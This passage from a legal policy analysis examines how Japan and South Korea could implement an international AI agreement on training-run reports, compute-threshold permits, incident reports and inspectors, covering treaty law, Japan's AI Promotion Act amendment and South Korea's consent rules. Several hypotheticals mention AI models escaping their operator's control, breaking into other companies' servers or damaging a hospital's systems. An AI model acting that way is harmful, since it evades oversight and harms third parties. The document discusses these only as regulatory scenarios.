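Courts would also be more likely to enforce clauses that protect developers from the state than clauses that impose duties on developers. Suppose the agreement said "the national agency shall not disclose a developer's trade secrets to other companies". This resembles the promise of a free interpreter because it identifies who is protected and what the state must not do. A developer might therefore be able to enforce its rights under the agreement in court before the government could enforce the developer's duties.

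### Why the treaty could not punish a developer

Article 31 of the Constitution forbids criminal penalties "except according to procedure established by law" (*The Constitution of Japan*, 1946, English text from Japanese Law Translation). Japanese courts read this as requiring the law to define the offence and the penalty as well as the trial procedure. The sample agreement contains no fines or prison terms, and a judge cannot invent them, even if a prosecutor argues that a treaty is also law. Two justices in the Sunagawa case did count treaties among the "laws" that courts may review. If treaties could create crimes, a government could also use the easier voting rule for treaties to enact a criminal law over the upper house's opposition.

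In the Sunagawa case, prosecutors charged the demonstrators under a 1952 statute protecting the American bases, not under the security treaty. The Government of Japan (2025) confirmed in reply to a questionnaire that Japan also passed a separate act for the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The sample agreement would need a similar act before a court could convict anyone of training without a permit.

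### What the treaty could still do

Judges can use a treaty to interpret domestic law even when they cannot apply it directly. In 1996 the Tokushima District Court relied on the civil rights covenant when it held that a prison had unlawfully limited a prisoner's meetings with his lawyers to 30 minutes. On appeal, the Takamatsu High Court used European human rights rulings to help interpret the covenant. Webster finds that courts have also used treaties as a standard for awarding damages against private persons in racial discrimination cases, despite the 1993 Osaka ruling.

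Interpretation could affect a developer in a civil suit. If a company trained a model above the agreed limit without a permit, then lost control of it, and the model damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue for negligence under the Civil Code. A judge could treat the limit as evidence of the care a reasonable developer would take, although the hospital would still have to prove that the company's carelessness caused the damage. A judge would have much less freedom in a criminal case, because Article 31 of the Constitution does not allow courts to extend an offence to conduct the statute does not cover.

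A treaty can also override a conflicting statute, even one the Diet passes later. Suppose a secrecy law barred the national agency from sending trade secrets abroad, but the sample agreement required the agency to forward every training report to the international body within 30 days. If the agreement's clause were clear enough, it would prevail and officials could send the reports. They would still need another law to make developers file them. Webster found that courts rarely go this far and usually interpret the treaty or the statute to avoid the conflict.

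### Legislating before ratification

The government tries to ensure that judges never face such conflicts. Its practice is called *kanzen tanpo shugi*, roughly "complete guarantee by legislation". Before Japan joins a treaty, officials check whether domestic law allows it to meet every obligation, and the Diet fills any gaps. Tezuka quotes an article on treaty practice which found that Japan almost never relies on applying a treaty directly in place of such legislation. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau also checks government bills against existing treaties, so strictly that some lawyers call it "the second Supreme Court", according to Matsuda.

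Japan signed the UN women's convention in 1980 and ratified it in 1985. In between, the Diet gave mothers the same right as fathers to pass on Japanese nationality and enacted an equal employment law. Bringing domestic law into line first can also delay ratification indefinitely. Japan has not ratified a 1958 convention on discrimination at work because, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it must first examine carefully whether domestic law is consistent with the convention.

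The practice has gaps, mainly in human rights. Webster notes that the Diet passed no new laws when Japan ratified the two main covenants or the convention on racial discrimination. The government evidently considered existing law sufficient, so defendants and prisoners later had to rely on the covenant in court. Matsuda adds that a check before ratification cannot account for how a treaty's obligations develop afterwards.

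The parties would update the sample agreement by changing its annex. If the Diet had written a permit threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP into a statute and the parties later halved the threshold in the annex, a developer could still train at 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP without a permit and commit no offence. The treaty's higher rank would not help, because only legislation could create the offence.

"Near-monist" therefore accurately describes the formal status of treaties in Japan but is a poor guide to how Japan regulates companies. For a developer, Japan would work much like a dualist state because the duties and penalties would come from an act of the Diet. The government would probably not ratify the sample agreement until that act had passed.

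## Binding developers through Japan's AI Promotion Act and administrative guidance

Japan's only statute specifically on AI, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, contains no penalties. Officials can study what developers do, ask them for information and advise them, but cannot punish a developer that refuses to answer. On 27 November 2026, the government outlined a bill that would require providers of the most capable AI services to take safety measures and report serious incidents, and would punish those that defied orders. The bill would cover much of the incident duty in the sample agreement, but would give the permit duty no legal basis because the government has decided against regulating AI development itself.

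### Why the Act has no penalties

The Act grew out of a study group that the government set up in mid-2024. In an interim report, *中間とりまとめ*, the AI Strategy Council and its study group (2025) compared statutes with guidelines. Officials can enforce a statute through penalties, but a rule that restricts people's rights has to be precise, and defining its scope takes time. Guidelines can keep up with the technology but depend on companies choosing to follow them. The group also thought that Japanese companies were so careful about compliance that a new rule might make them hold back more than it required. It recommended regulating by statute only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily, and argued that even a statutory duty without penalties would have some effect on them.

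The government took this advice. Jiji Press' *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (20 January 2025) reported that the government would leave penalties and improvement orders out of the bill. Officials would instead investigate harmful cases, advise the companies involved and publish the names of malicious ones.

The study group delivered its report on 4 February. The Cabinet approved the bill and sent it to the Diet on 28 February, according to the lawyer Fukuoka's *AI新法を読み解く* (福岡, 2025). The Diet passed it on 28 May, and most of the Act took effect when it was promulgated on 4 June. According to the Cabinet Office's web page on the Act, the rest took effect on 1 September, including the provisions that set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of all ministers under the prime minister.

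### The provisions that matter for an international commitment

The Act has 28 articles, most of them instructions to the state. Only Article 7 addresses companies in substance, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. If Japan joined the sample agreement, the AI Strategic Headquarters could, without a Diet vote, revise its guideline to ask developers to report large training runs, but developers could still decline.

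Article 7 requires businesses that use AI commercially to cooperate with national and local government measures. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a set of slides on the Act, also states that businesses "must cooperate". But the Act does not specify what a company has to hand over or by when, and refusing carries no sanction. A ministry could cite Article 7 when asking a company how much compute a training run had used, but could do little if the company never replied.

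Under Article 16, officials can collect information on trends in AI research and use, and analyse cases in which someone has used AI for improper purposes or by inappropriate methods and infringed people's rights or interests. They can respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures". The last phrase does not cover binding orders, because under Japanese law an agency needs clear statutory authority to restrict a company's rights. Officials can also analyse cases only after harm has happened. A large training run that goes smoothly infringes nobody's rights, so they could ask about it only as part of their general collection of information.

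Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions also requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary, but sets no deadline. In the second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, the government promised an active and continuous review of the rules, which led to the planned amendment.

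### How the Hiroshima Process reached companies

The Hiroshima Process code is not binding, but Japanese ministries built it into documents that companies use. In the AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, the communications and economy ministries incorporated the Hiroshima principles and asked developers of advanced systems to follow the code. They have updated the guidelines several times, most recently on 31 March 2026.

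The study group wanted the guideline under the new Act to follow the same norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted it on 19 December 2025, less than four months after the Act took full effect. In the draft structure the Cabinet Office presented in November 2025, the points for research bodies and businesses were transparency and sincere accountability, thorough safety, and sustainable innovation. These points are too general to establish whether a company should disclose a training run.

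Voluntary reports to the OECD on the Hiroshima code are more specific. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they assess and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers without auditing them.

The government can produce guidelines and plans quickly. In June 2026 it allowed less than a week for comments on a draft of the second Basic Plan. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟, 2026), a business group, complained that this was too short to gather industry's views and asked for about a month. It added that the government had handled the Article 13 guideline similarly. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to allow at least 30 days for comments on binding orders, but the association accepted that consultation on the plan was voluntary.

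Non-binding rules can also extend to foreign companies, at least on paper. In August 2026 the government issued principles urging generative AI companies to disclose how they collect training data. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* described the principles as not legally binding, and The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reported that they covered overseas companies serving Japan.

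### The legal limits of administrative guidance

When an official asks a particular company to do something that it is legally free to decline, Japanese lawyers call the request administrative guidance. Ministries have long relied on it, partly because companies that deal with the same ministry for decades have reasons to stay on good terms. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 limits the pressure that officials can apply:

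- Under Article 32, officials must stay within their agency's responsibilities and rely on voluntary cooperation. They must not treat a company unfavourably because it refused.
- Under Article 34, an agency with licensing powers must not hint at using them to force compliance when it cannot or does not intend to use them.
- Under Article 35, officials must make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible for the request. They must normally put it in writing if the company asks.
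- Under Article 36, an agency that intends to give the same guidance to many companies must normally set out its common content beforehand and publish it.

The rules reflect earlier court decisions. In one case, Tokyo officials delayed approving a block of flats while they urged the builder to settle a dispute with the neighbours. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that officials could not normally keep withholding approval once the builder had seriously and clearly refused to cooperate further, and the builder won damages.

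Suppose the Cabinet Office asked a Tokyo developer to postpone a training run above the sample agreement's limit. The developer could demand the request in writing, refuse, and start the run the next day. Officials could not retaliate by delaying an unrelated licence.

The government has admitted that requests do not always work. A draft that its working group on AI law considered on 18 November 2026 said that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a report on the draft by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, notes that the draft named neither the companies nor the investigations. The admission does not show how common refusals are, but it undercuts the study group's hope that a statutory duty would influence companies even without penalties.

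Article 16 does not mention publishing the names of companies that refuse to cooperate. Officials could probably name a company to warn the public about a dangerous service, since the article lets them provide information. If they named a company simply because it had refused to cooperate, the company could argue that they were punishing it in breach of Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act.

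### Why a Cabinet order cannot fill the gap

The Cabinet cannot add the missing duties by decree. The constitution bars Cabinet orders from imposing penalties without authorisation by statute. Article 11 of the Cabinet Act also bars them from imposing duties or restricting rights without such authorisation, even if no penalty is attached. Ministerial ordinances face a similar limit.

Courts also check whether an order stays within its statutory authority. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a health ministry ordinance that banned online and mail-order sales of many non-prescription medicines. The statute let the ministry regulate how pharmacies sold medicines, but the court found that it did not clearly authorise a ban that restricted the freedom to do business so severely. A Cabinet order requiring permits for AI training would have even less statutory support, because the AI Promotion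 Act lets Cabinet orders settle how the AI Strategic Headquarters works but does not authorise orders that impose duties on developers.

A statute can leave technical details to an order as long as the Diet has defined the offence and the maximum penalty. For example, an amended Act could make it an offence for the provider of a "designated AI service" to disobey a safety order, and let a Cabinet order specify how capable a service must be to qualify.

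### The planned amendment

In October 2026 the government set up a seven-member working group, led by University of Tokyo professor Joji Shishido, to review the law. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) describes its first two meetings.

At the first meeting, on 28 October, members thought that Article 16 worked in some respects and not in others, and one suggested that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Another asked whether officials could demand reports when harm was only likely, since the article assumes that harm has already occurred. Members also noted that existing industry laws apply mainly to the use of AI and leave model development and testing unregulated. Others warned against treating every problem as one for AI law, and feared that companies unsure whether a rule applied to them would become too cautious.

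For the second meeting, on 11 November, officials prepared a grid that divided AI systems into those above and below some level of capability, and risks into specified risks and all others. They saw a strong need for legislation only where a highly capable system posed a specified risk, and left everything else to existing laws and guidelines. They proposed a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, and powers to make recommendations and issue orders, with penalties for disobeying an order.

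By 18 November, when members considered a fuller draft by circulating it among themselves, this had become five matters for the law:

- providers must take measures to keep their AI services safe;
- they must report serious harm, and the government can also demand reports;
- the government can recommend safety measures and order companies to take them;
- companies face penalties for breaching the reporting duty or defying an order;
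- the AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates AI models, takes on a larger role.

The draft describes the penalties as indirect, meaning that a provider would not commit an offence merely by having poor safeguards. According to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, the government would first recommend improvements, then order them if the provider did nothing, and punish the provider only if it still refused. At the first meeting, members had also discussed emergency orders and immediate penalties for cases that threatened public safety, but the draft rejects immediate penalties.

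The draft is less clear about incident reports. Its list of contents includes penalties for breaching the reporting duty, which suggests that a provider could commit an offence by concealing a serious incident. Elsewhere the draft refers to penalties for companies that fail to respond to an official request. If the bill follows that wording, a provider could stay silent without penalty until officials learned of the incident from someone else.

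A government panel presented the bill's outline on 27 November. *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News, confirms the main duties and powers and adds that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. According to IT之家, providers would have to make their systems refuse questions about cyberattack methods or making biological weapons, and prevent them from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. People who only use AI would face no penalties.

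The size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported fines of up to 100 million yen for companies, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safeguards. Faisal writes for a small Pakistani technology site, and neither the Jiji report nor the summary of Kyodo's includes these details. The draft of 18 November set no amounts. The figures are plausible because Japan's personal information law has the same maximum penalties for defying an order from the privacy regulator. That law also uses the same sequence of recommendation and order, and lets the regulator inspect premises.

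A fine of 100 million yen, about 630,000 dollars, would matter little to the largest developers. In the working group's comparison, the European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, and American state laws such as California's allow civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars. A company might worry more about an order backed by the threat of prison for a manager.

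### Which services would count

The government intends to select services based on their capability and their use in Japan. To be selected, a service would have to be able to play a central part in causing serious harm. The draft focuses on cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that could seriously disrupt society. Specialised systems with little potential for such harm might be exempt, and companies that only build another firm's model into their products would probably not have the full duties.

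Nobody has yet settled how to measure capability. The papers for the first meeting compared the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute with the 10²⁶ FLOP in American state laws. Members expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall and thought the law might also need tests of what a model can do. The study group had also observed in 2025 that some highly capable models did not depend on scale. If Japan relied on tests alone, it would struggle to match its law to the sample agreement, which uses compute. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, but they can't run tests until there is a model to examine.

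Foreign services would count if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. The study group argued in 2025 that exempting foreign companies would put domestic ones at a disadvantage, and suggested dealing with foreign companies through their Japanese branches or representatives. That works for a company with an office in Tokyo, but Japan would find it much harder to collect a fine from one without staff or assets in the country.

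### What the companies wanted

NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave evidence at the meeting on 11 November. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI. 日本時事新聞 summarises three of the others.

Anthropic's Japanese arm considered voluntary measures insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models, including mandatory incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept each other's model evaluations and reports, and asked Japan to count a company's voluntary Hiroshima Process report towards the company's legal duties. That would work only if the report's questions matched what the law required.

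Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company releases a service. It wanted to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan, and to fit them into the existing system for cyber incidents. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its country of origin or whether it published its model weights. Under Google's proposal, a model that escaped its operator's control but did no damage in Japan might never be officially reported, although the sample agreement would require a report.

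SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It was also concerned that Japanese companies would carry most of the burden if the law could not reach services based abroad. The draft incorporates much of this, with commitments to align Japan's rules with those of other countries, avoid duplicate reports, take account of business secrets and include foreign services.

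### Why the government will not regulate development itself

The draft of 18 November says it is inappropriate to regulate AI development or use as such. Japan wants to promote research and improve its international competitiveness, and the government sees no need to change that policy. It would legislate only for unknown risks that existing laws do not cover, or where harm on an unprecedented scale has become a concrete possibility. In 2025, the study group had given two further reasons for restraint: systems under development are not yet in use, and information about them is often confidential.

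These are reasonable arguments for leaving most research alone. They are weaker for the largest training runs, because a developer's own staff may use a powerful model long before customers can, and a model could escape its operator's control during testing. The working group itself noticed that development and testing lacked rules.

### The sample agreement under the present and amended Act

| Duty | Present Act | Amended Act, as outlined |
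|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Voluntary answers to official requests | Reports on demand from covered providers when serious harm has occurred or is likely; no routine reports of training runs |
| Report serious incidents | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered providers |
| Train above the limit only with a permit | No | No |
| Admit international inspectors | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees; any new right of entry would probably be for Japanese officials |

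Even the incident duty would be incomplete, because the draft does not mention permission to share incident reports with an international body. Export controls could restrict some transfers of technology abroad, but they do not require a permit to train a model in Japan.

The amended Act would also cover a different group of companies from the sample agreement. The agreement applies to developers that train models in Japan, wherever their customers are, while the amendment applies to services that people in Japan use, wherever the models are trained. A Tokyo company that trained a very large model only for internal research would have duties under the agreement but probably none under the amended Act. An American laboratory that trained its models in Texas and had millions of Japanese users would probably have duties under the amended Act but none under the agreement.

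The gap on training reports is the easiest to close. Before the bill reaches the Diet, the government could amend it to require companies to notify officials of any training run in Japan above a threshold set by Cabinet order, with a penalty for ignoring a demand to report. Companies could still train whatever they liked. A permit requirement would abandon the decision not to regulate development, and Google, which objects even to duties before release, would presumably oppose it.

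## National Assembly consent and the legal force of treaties in South Korea

A treaty approved by South Korea's single-chamber National Assembly has the same rank as a statute, so a later statute can override it. In Japan, a treaty approved by the Diet outranks ordinary statutes. The sample agreement would need the Assembly's consent, mainly because it restricts what companies may do, which the Constitution allows only by statute. The agreement would then become South Korean law, but it contains no penalties, and the Supreme Court has refused to let private parties sue under trade treaties that set out duties between governments. Developers' duties would therefore have to come from a statute, as in Japan.

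### The constitutional rules

Four provisions govern treaties, in the English text of KLRI's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987). Article 73 gives the president the power to conclude and ratify them. Under Article 89(3), proposed treaties must first go to the State Council, a cabinet that the president chairs. Article 6(1) gives "treaties duly concluded and promulgated under the Constitution" the same effect as domestic laws. Article 60(1) gives the National Assembly the right to consent to seven kinds of treaty:

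1. treaties on mutual assistance or mutual security;
2. treaties concerning important international organisations;
3. treaties of friendship, trade and navigation;
4. treaties that restrict sovereignty;
5. peace treaties;
6. treaties that place an important financial burden on the state or the people;
7. treaties on legislative matters.

Consent requires a majority of the members present, and more than half of all members must attend. Ordinary bills need the same majority, so a South Korean government that can win approval for a treaty can normally also pass the law to carry it out. A Japanese government without an upper-house majority might win approval for a treaty but be unable to pass the law.

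The Constitution does not define "important" or "legislative matters", so officials have room to decide that a treaty needs no vote. The Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea had concluded 3,379 treaties by January 2021, and that only 707 of them, about 21%, had gone through the Assembly. Members had repeatedly proposed a law on the consent procedure, but the bills lapsed after opposition from the government and others.

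### From negotiation to promulgation

*Treaty Making by the ROK*, a guide by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out the steps for a multilateral treaty:

1. The ministries concerned decide whether South Korea should join.
2. The Foreign Ministry's International Legal Affairs Bureau prepares a Korean text and considers whether the treaty calls for reservations or new legislation.
3. The Ministry of Government Legislation, which reviews legal texts for the government, examines the treaty. It decides whether the Assembly must consent, taking account of the bureau's opinion.
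4. Vice-ministers discuss the treaty, usually on a Thursday, and the State Council deliberates on it, usually on a Tuesday.
5. The foreign minister, the prime minister and then the president approve the text, and a representative signs it.
6. If the treaty needs consent, the government submits a ratification bill to the Assembly.
7. The bureau deposits the instrument of ratification with the treaty's depositary.
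8. The interior ministry promulgates the treaty in the official gazette, which gives it domestic effect.

South Korea has already signed the sample agreement, so the main steps left would be the Assembly's vote, ratification and promulgation. If the Assembly refused consent, the government could not promulgate the agreement, and it would not become domestic law.

Amendments follow the same procedure. If the parties lowered the compute threshold in the annex, officials would have to review the change and decide whether it needed another vote. As in Japan, the parties could probably avoid a new vote by including a simpler amendment procedure in the agreement.

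### When a text counts as a treaty

Whether a treaty needs the National Assembly's consent depends on its content, whatever its title. In April 1999 the Constitutional Court examined the status of forces agreement, which governs American troops and bases in South Korea, in a dispute over private land that those troops were using. The Court held that it was a treaty requiring consent, although the word "agreement" suggested that the executive could conclude it alone. It required consent because it dealt with the status of foreign forces, placed financial burdens on the state and covered legislative matters. The Assembly had consented, and the Court upheld the agreement.

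A developer could use this ruling if the government concluded an AI "arrangement" without a vote and then relied on it to stop a training run. The developer could argue that the arrangement restricted its business, that it therefore needed consent, and that without consent it could not have the force of a statute.

The Court took a different approach to the 2015 agreement with Japan on "comfort women", the women and girls, many of them Korean, whom Japan forced into military brothels before and during the Second World War. The two foreign ministers announced the agreement at a press conference. Japan apologised and promised one billion yen for a foundation to support survivors, and both governments declared the issue finally and irreversibly resolved. Survivors and relatives complained that the agreement violated their constitutional rights.

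In December 2019, after almost four years, the Court declined to review the 2015 "comfort women" deal (Lee, 2019, *Court rejects constitutionality ruling for 2015 'comfort women' deal*). All nine justices considered it a non-binding political agreement that left the women's legal rights intact, including the right to seek compensation. Manila Bulletin's *S. Korea court rejects attempt to repeal Japan sex slave deal* gives two of their reasons. Neither country had put the agreement through parliamentary approval or cabinet deliberation, and the text was vague about what each government had to do and what would follow if either failed to do so.

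The same reasoning would apply to the Seoul Declaration and other non-binding AI commitments. They do not change anyone's legal position, so citizens could not ask a court to enforce them, nor could developers ask for them to be struck down.

The Court's first reason is open to abuse. If the lack of a vote is evidence that a text is not a treaty, a government that wrongly avoids the Assembly strengthens its own case. The 1999 ruling is a better guide because it was based on what the text did. How vague a text is also makes a more useful test than the procedure it went through. An AI agreement with a compute threshold, a filing deadline and a duty to admit inspectors would be hard to describe as merely political.

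### The 2025 investment memorandum

The government's freedom to choose an agreement's label became a major political issue after South Korea and the United States signed a memorandum on strategic investment on 14 November 2025. South Korea undertook to pursue investments of $350 billion, and the United States lowered tariffs on South Korean goods. This included $150 billion for shipbuilding, and annual funding was capped at $20 billion, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026).

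The opposition People Power Party argued that the memorandum needed consent under Article 60(1), which covers treaties that impose major financial burdens. It also thought that ratification would preserve some leverage over Washington. In The Asia Business Daily's *People Power Party Holds Review Meeting on Special Act on Investment*, one of the party's committee chairs pointed out that the United States could impose tariffs if South Korea refused to provide the money.

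The governing Democratic Party preferred a special act. Kim Youngbae, its secretary on the foreign affairs committee, argued in a radio interview that a memorandum was fundamentally different from a treaty or a law (The Asia Business Daily, *Kim Youngbae*). The memorandum also contained a clause stating that it created no legally binding rights or obligations.

The terms of the deal favoured the government's approach. The tariff cuts would apply from the first day of the month in which a bill reached the Assembly, so the Democratic Party introduced one on 26 November. The United States then cut its tariff on cars to 15% and backdated the cut. In January 2026, Democratic Party members called the demand for ratification self-destructive, according to The Asia Business Daily.

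In February the two parties agreed to send the bill to a 16-member special committee chaired by the opposition. The US Supreme Court then ruled the American "reciprocal" tariffs illegal, which started a new argument about whether South Korea should hurry. But the committee approved the bill unanimously on 9 March, and the Assembly passed it three days later by 226 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions, as The Asia Business Daily's *Legislative Follow-Up to Korea-U.S. Trade Negotiations* reported. The dispute ended with a statute to implement the memorandum, but without a vote on consent to the memorandum itself.

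The act gave Assembly members some control over the money. According to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026), the government may support a commercially unviable investment for unavoidable reasons such as national security, but only with prior consent from the relevant committee. Members had less control over the terms of the deal. Kim and Kim (2026) reported that members copied the memorandum's clause on "commercial reasonableness" unchanged because they feared that extra wording would provoke American objections.

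The opposition's argument was strong on the purpose of Article 60(1), since few treaties could cost the country more than the memorandum. The government's reading of the wording was also reasonable, because the article covers treaties and both governments had denied that the memorandum was legally binding. Under that reading, however, a government could avoid a vote by adding a sentence that denies a text legal force, even if the other side can enforce the text with tariffs.

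Opposition members were also unlikely to settle the question in court. In 2007 the Constitutional Court dismissed a case brought by Assembly members because the government had not submitted side agreements on rice imports for consent. The court held that the right of consent belongs to the Assembly as a whole, so individual members could not sue to protect it. A governing party with a majority can therefore prevent the Assembly from bringing a case.

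A government could handle an AI agreement in the same way, by signing a non-binding memorandum on reporting training runs and then passing an act that requires the reports. South Korean developers would have the same duties as under a treaty. The main difference is that the Assembly could later repeal the act without breaching international law.

Ministries can also make arrangements with their foreign counterparts on matters within their powers. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs advises that these arrangements must not create rights or obligations for states. South Korea's AI safety institute could use such an arrangement to exchange warnings about dangerous models with Japan's institute, but it could not promise that developers would supply the information.

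### The rank of treaties with and without consent

Yun (2025), in *Dualist Dilemma in International Human Rights Law at the Korean Constitutional Court*, reports that scholars disagree about the rank of treaties. Most constitutional lawyers think that treaties with the Assembly's consent rank with statutes and that all others rank lower. Most international lawyers think that both kinds rank with statutes, because Article 6(1) does not distinguish between them. Chung (2020), in *Korea's Judicial Interpretation and Application of International Law*, reports that the prevailing view gives treaties without consent the same rank as the decrees and rules that the executive issues under a statute.

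The prevailing view fits the rest of the Constitution better. Article 37(2) allows the state to restrict people's rights only by statute, and Article 75 allows presidential decrees only on matters delegated by statute or to enforce a statute. If a treaty made without the National Assembly's consent had the force of a statute, the president could use one to avoid both limits. Under the prevailing view, a developer could defeat such a treaty by showing that it conflicted with a statute.

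No treaty has the same rank as the Constitution. In 2013 the Constitutional Court considered a claim that the free trade agreement with the United States had in effect amended the Constitution and so required a referendum. The Court rejected the claim because the agreement needed the Assembly's consent and had only the force of a statute, according to LegalEngine's *Korea-U.S. FTA and the Right to National Referendum*. The Court can also review treaties of this rank as it reviews statutes. A developer could therefore argue that the sample agreement's permit clause violated the freedom of occupation in Article 15, but at least six of the nine justices would have to agree.

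An approved treaty and a statute have equal legal force, so a judge must decide which prevails when they conflict. In a report to the UN committee on torture, quoted by Chung, the government explained that the later law prevails over the earlier one, and the more specific over the more general. If the Assembly consented to the sample agreement and two years later passed an act exempting national AI projects from training permits, a South Korean court would probably apply the exemption, and the state would be in breach of the agreement.

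Because treaties rank equally with statutes, a treaty with the Assembly's consent could in principle help to create a crime in South Korea. In a 1998 customs case, the Constitutional Court held that the agreement establishing the World Trade Organization (WTO) had the same effect as domestic law, so a new offence or heavier sentence resulting from it was equivalent to punishment under a domestic statute. The sample agreement could not help to create a crime, because it does not define an offence or set a penalty.

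### Who can rely on a treaty in court

South Korean courts made their strongest use of a treaty in a dispute over school meals. The council of North Jeolla province passed an ordinance that required schools to give priority to domestic farm produce and subsidised them for buying it. According to Kim's *WTO規範의 國內的 效力과 관련 國內法制의 改善方案*, the province's education superintendent challenged the ordinance. The Supreme Court struck it down in September 2005. GATT, the trade agreement on which the Kyoto silk weavers had relied, forbids states to treat imports less favourably than domestic goods. The Court reasoned that GATT had the force of domestic law because the Assembly had consented to it in 1994. In 2008 the Court struck down a similar ordinance in South Gyeongsang province.

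The ruling has limited reach. A public official brought the case under a special procedure for testing local ordinances, which rank below statutes. *Trade laws and regulations in Korea* describes scholars who confine the ruling to such cases and think that a national statute might prevail over WTO rules. If a city passed an ordinance creating a zone where developers could train without permits, a national official could probably use the sample agreement to have it annulled. The ruling would not help the official punish a developer that had trained there.

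In January 2009, the Supreme Court held that a private company could not rely on the WTO's anti-dumping agreement in a South Korean court. South Korea had imposed anti-dumping duties of 29.41% on Shanghai ASA, a Chinese exporter of ceramic tiles, for selling tiles at unfairly low prices. The company asked the courts to cancel the duties, arguing in part that they violated the agreement. The Seoul Administrative Court considered that argument and rejected it. The Supreme Court also upheld the duties, but held that the lower court should not have considered the argument at all, because the agreement created rights and obligations between member states, which had their own procedure for settling disputes.

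In 2015 the Court applied this reasoning to large retailers that had challenged local limits on their opening hours. It added that an agreement of this kind has no direct effect on private parties "unless special circumstances exist" (Chung's translation). The Court did not need to decide what those circumstances might be. The most obvious example would be a clause that expressly grants rights to companies.

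These rulings would hinder both sides in a dispute over AI. A developer that lost its permit could not have the decision annulled merely because the national agency had ignored a deadline in the sample agreement. A citizen who feared an unlicensed training run could not use the agreement to make the agency stop it. Both would need a right under domestic law. A later anti-dumping ruling, summarised by the law firm Shin & Kim, shows that such rights can be narrow. An exporter could not challenge the rule imposing the duties, because the importers had to pay them. If an AI rule placed obligations only on the owner of a data centre, a developer that rented its chips might also be unable to challenge it.

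In 2001, however, the Constitutional Court held that provisions protecting the International Monetary Fund and its staff from lawsuits could, by their nature, apply directly. A South Korean judge could probably dismiss a developer's suit against an international inspector on the same basis, if the Assembly had consented to a clear immunity clause.

Courts also use treaties to interpret statutes. Chung notes that judges have continued to consult the WTO agreements since 2009 to understand the customs law based on them. They could read an AI statute the same way, for example by using the sample agreement's definition of a serious incident if the statute did not define the term.

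Claims based on human rights treaties alone have had limited success in South Korean courts. Yun cites a survey of 3,186 decisions from 1992 to 2019 that mentioned these treaties. Courts accepted the treaty-based claim in only 120 of them. The figure somewhat exaggerates judges' reluctance, because the great majority of the cases concerned one issue, conscientious objection to military service. Still, a citizen who invoked an AI treaty to protect privacy or equality would be unwise to rely on it alone.

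### Classifying the sample agreement

The sample agreement would need the Assembly's consent under at least two of the seven categories.

| Duty | Ground for consent | How clear the ground is |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Legislative matters | Fairly clear; companies must disclose confidential information, and officials must be able to send it abroad |
| Report serious incidents | Legislative matters | Less clear if existing law already requires similar reports |
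| Train above the limit only with a permit | Legislative matters | Very clear; the duty bans a lawful business activity without official permission |
| Admit international inspectors | Restriction of sovereignty; legislative matters | Very clear; foreign officials would exercise powers on South Korean soil |

A separate treaty limited to incident reports might avoid a National Assembly vote because South Korea already has an AI Basic Act with safety duties for some large systems. Officials could argue that a treaty does not concern legislative matters if it requires no change to the law. Japan's Ohira principles rule out this argument because they cover agreements that oblige the state to maintain existing legislation, but the South Korean Constitution has no equivalent wording.

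The agreement as a whole could also fall under other categories. The body that receives the training reports might count as an important international organisation, particularly if it also employs the inspectors. The financial category would apply only if membership cost far more than the usual contributions to such bodies.

Since the permit and inspection duties clearly need consent, the government would have little reason to dispute whether the rest do. It could submit the ratification bill with a bill setting out the procedures and penalties, and the same majority could pass both.

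## Using South Korea's AI Basic Act to carry out international obligations

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on developers of very large AI models. The government can change the training compute threshold for those duties, and much of what developers have to report, without a vote in the National Assembly. The Assembly would have to amend the Act to require training permits, raise the low fines or admit foreign inspectors. The safety duties have had little effect on domestic companies, because no South Korean model had reached the compute threshold by early 2026.

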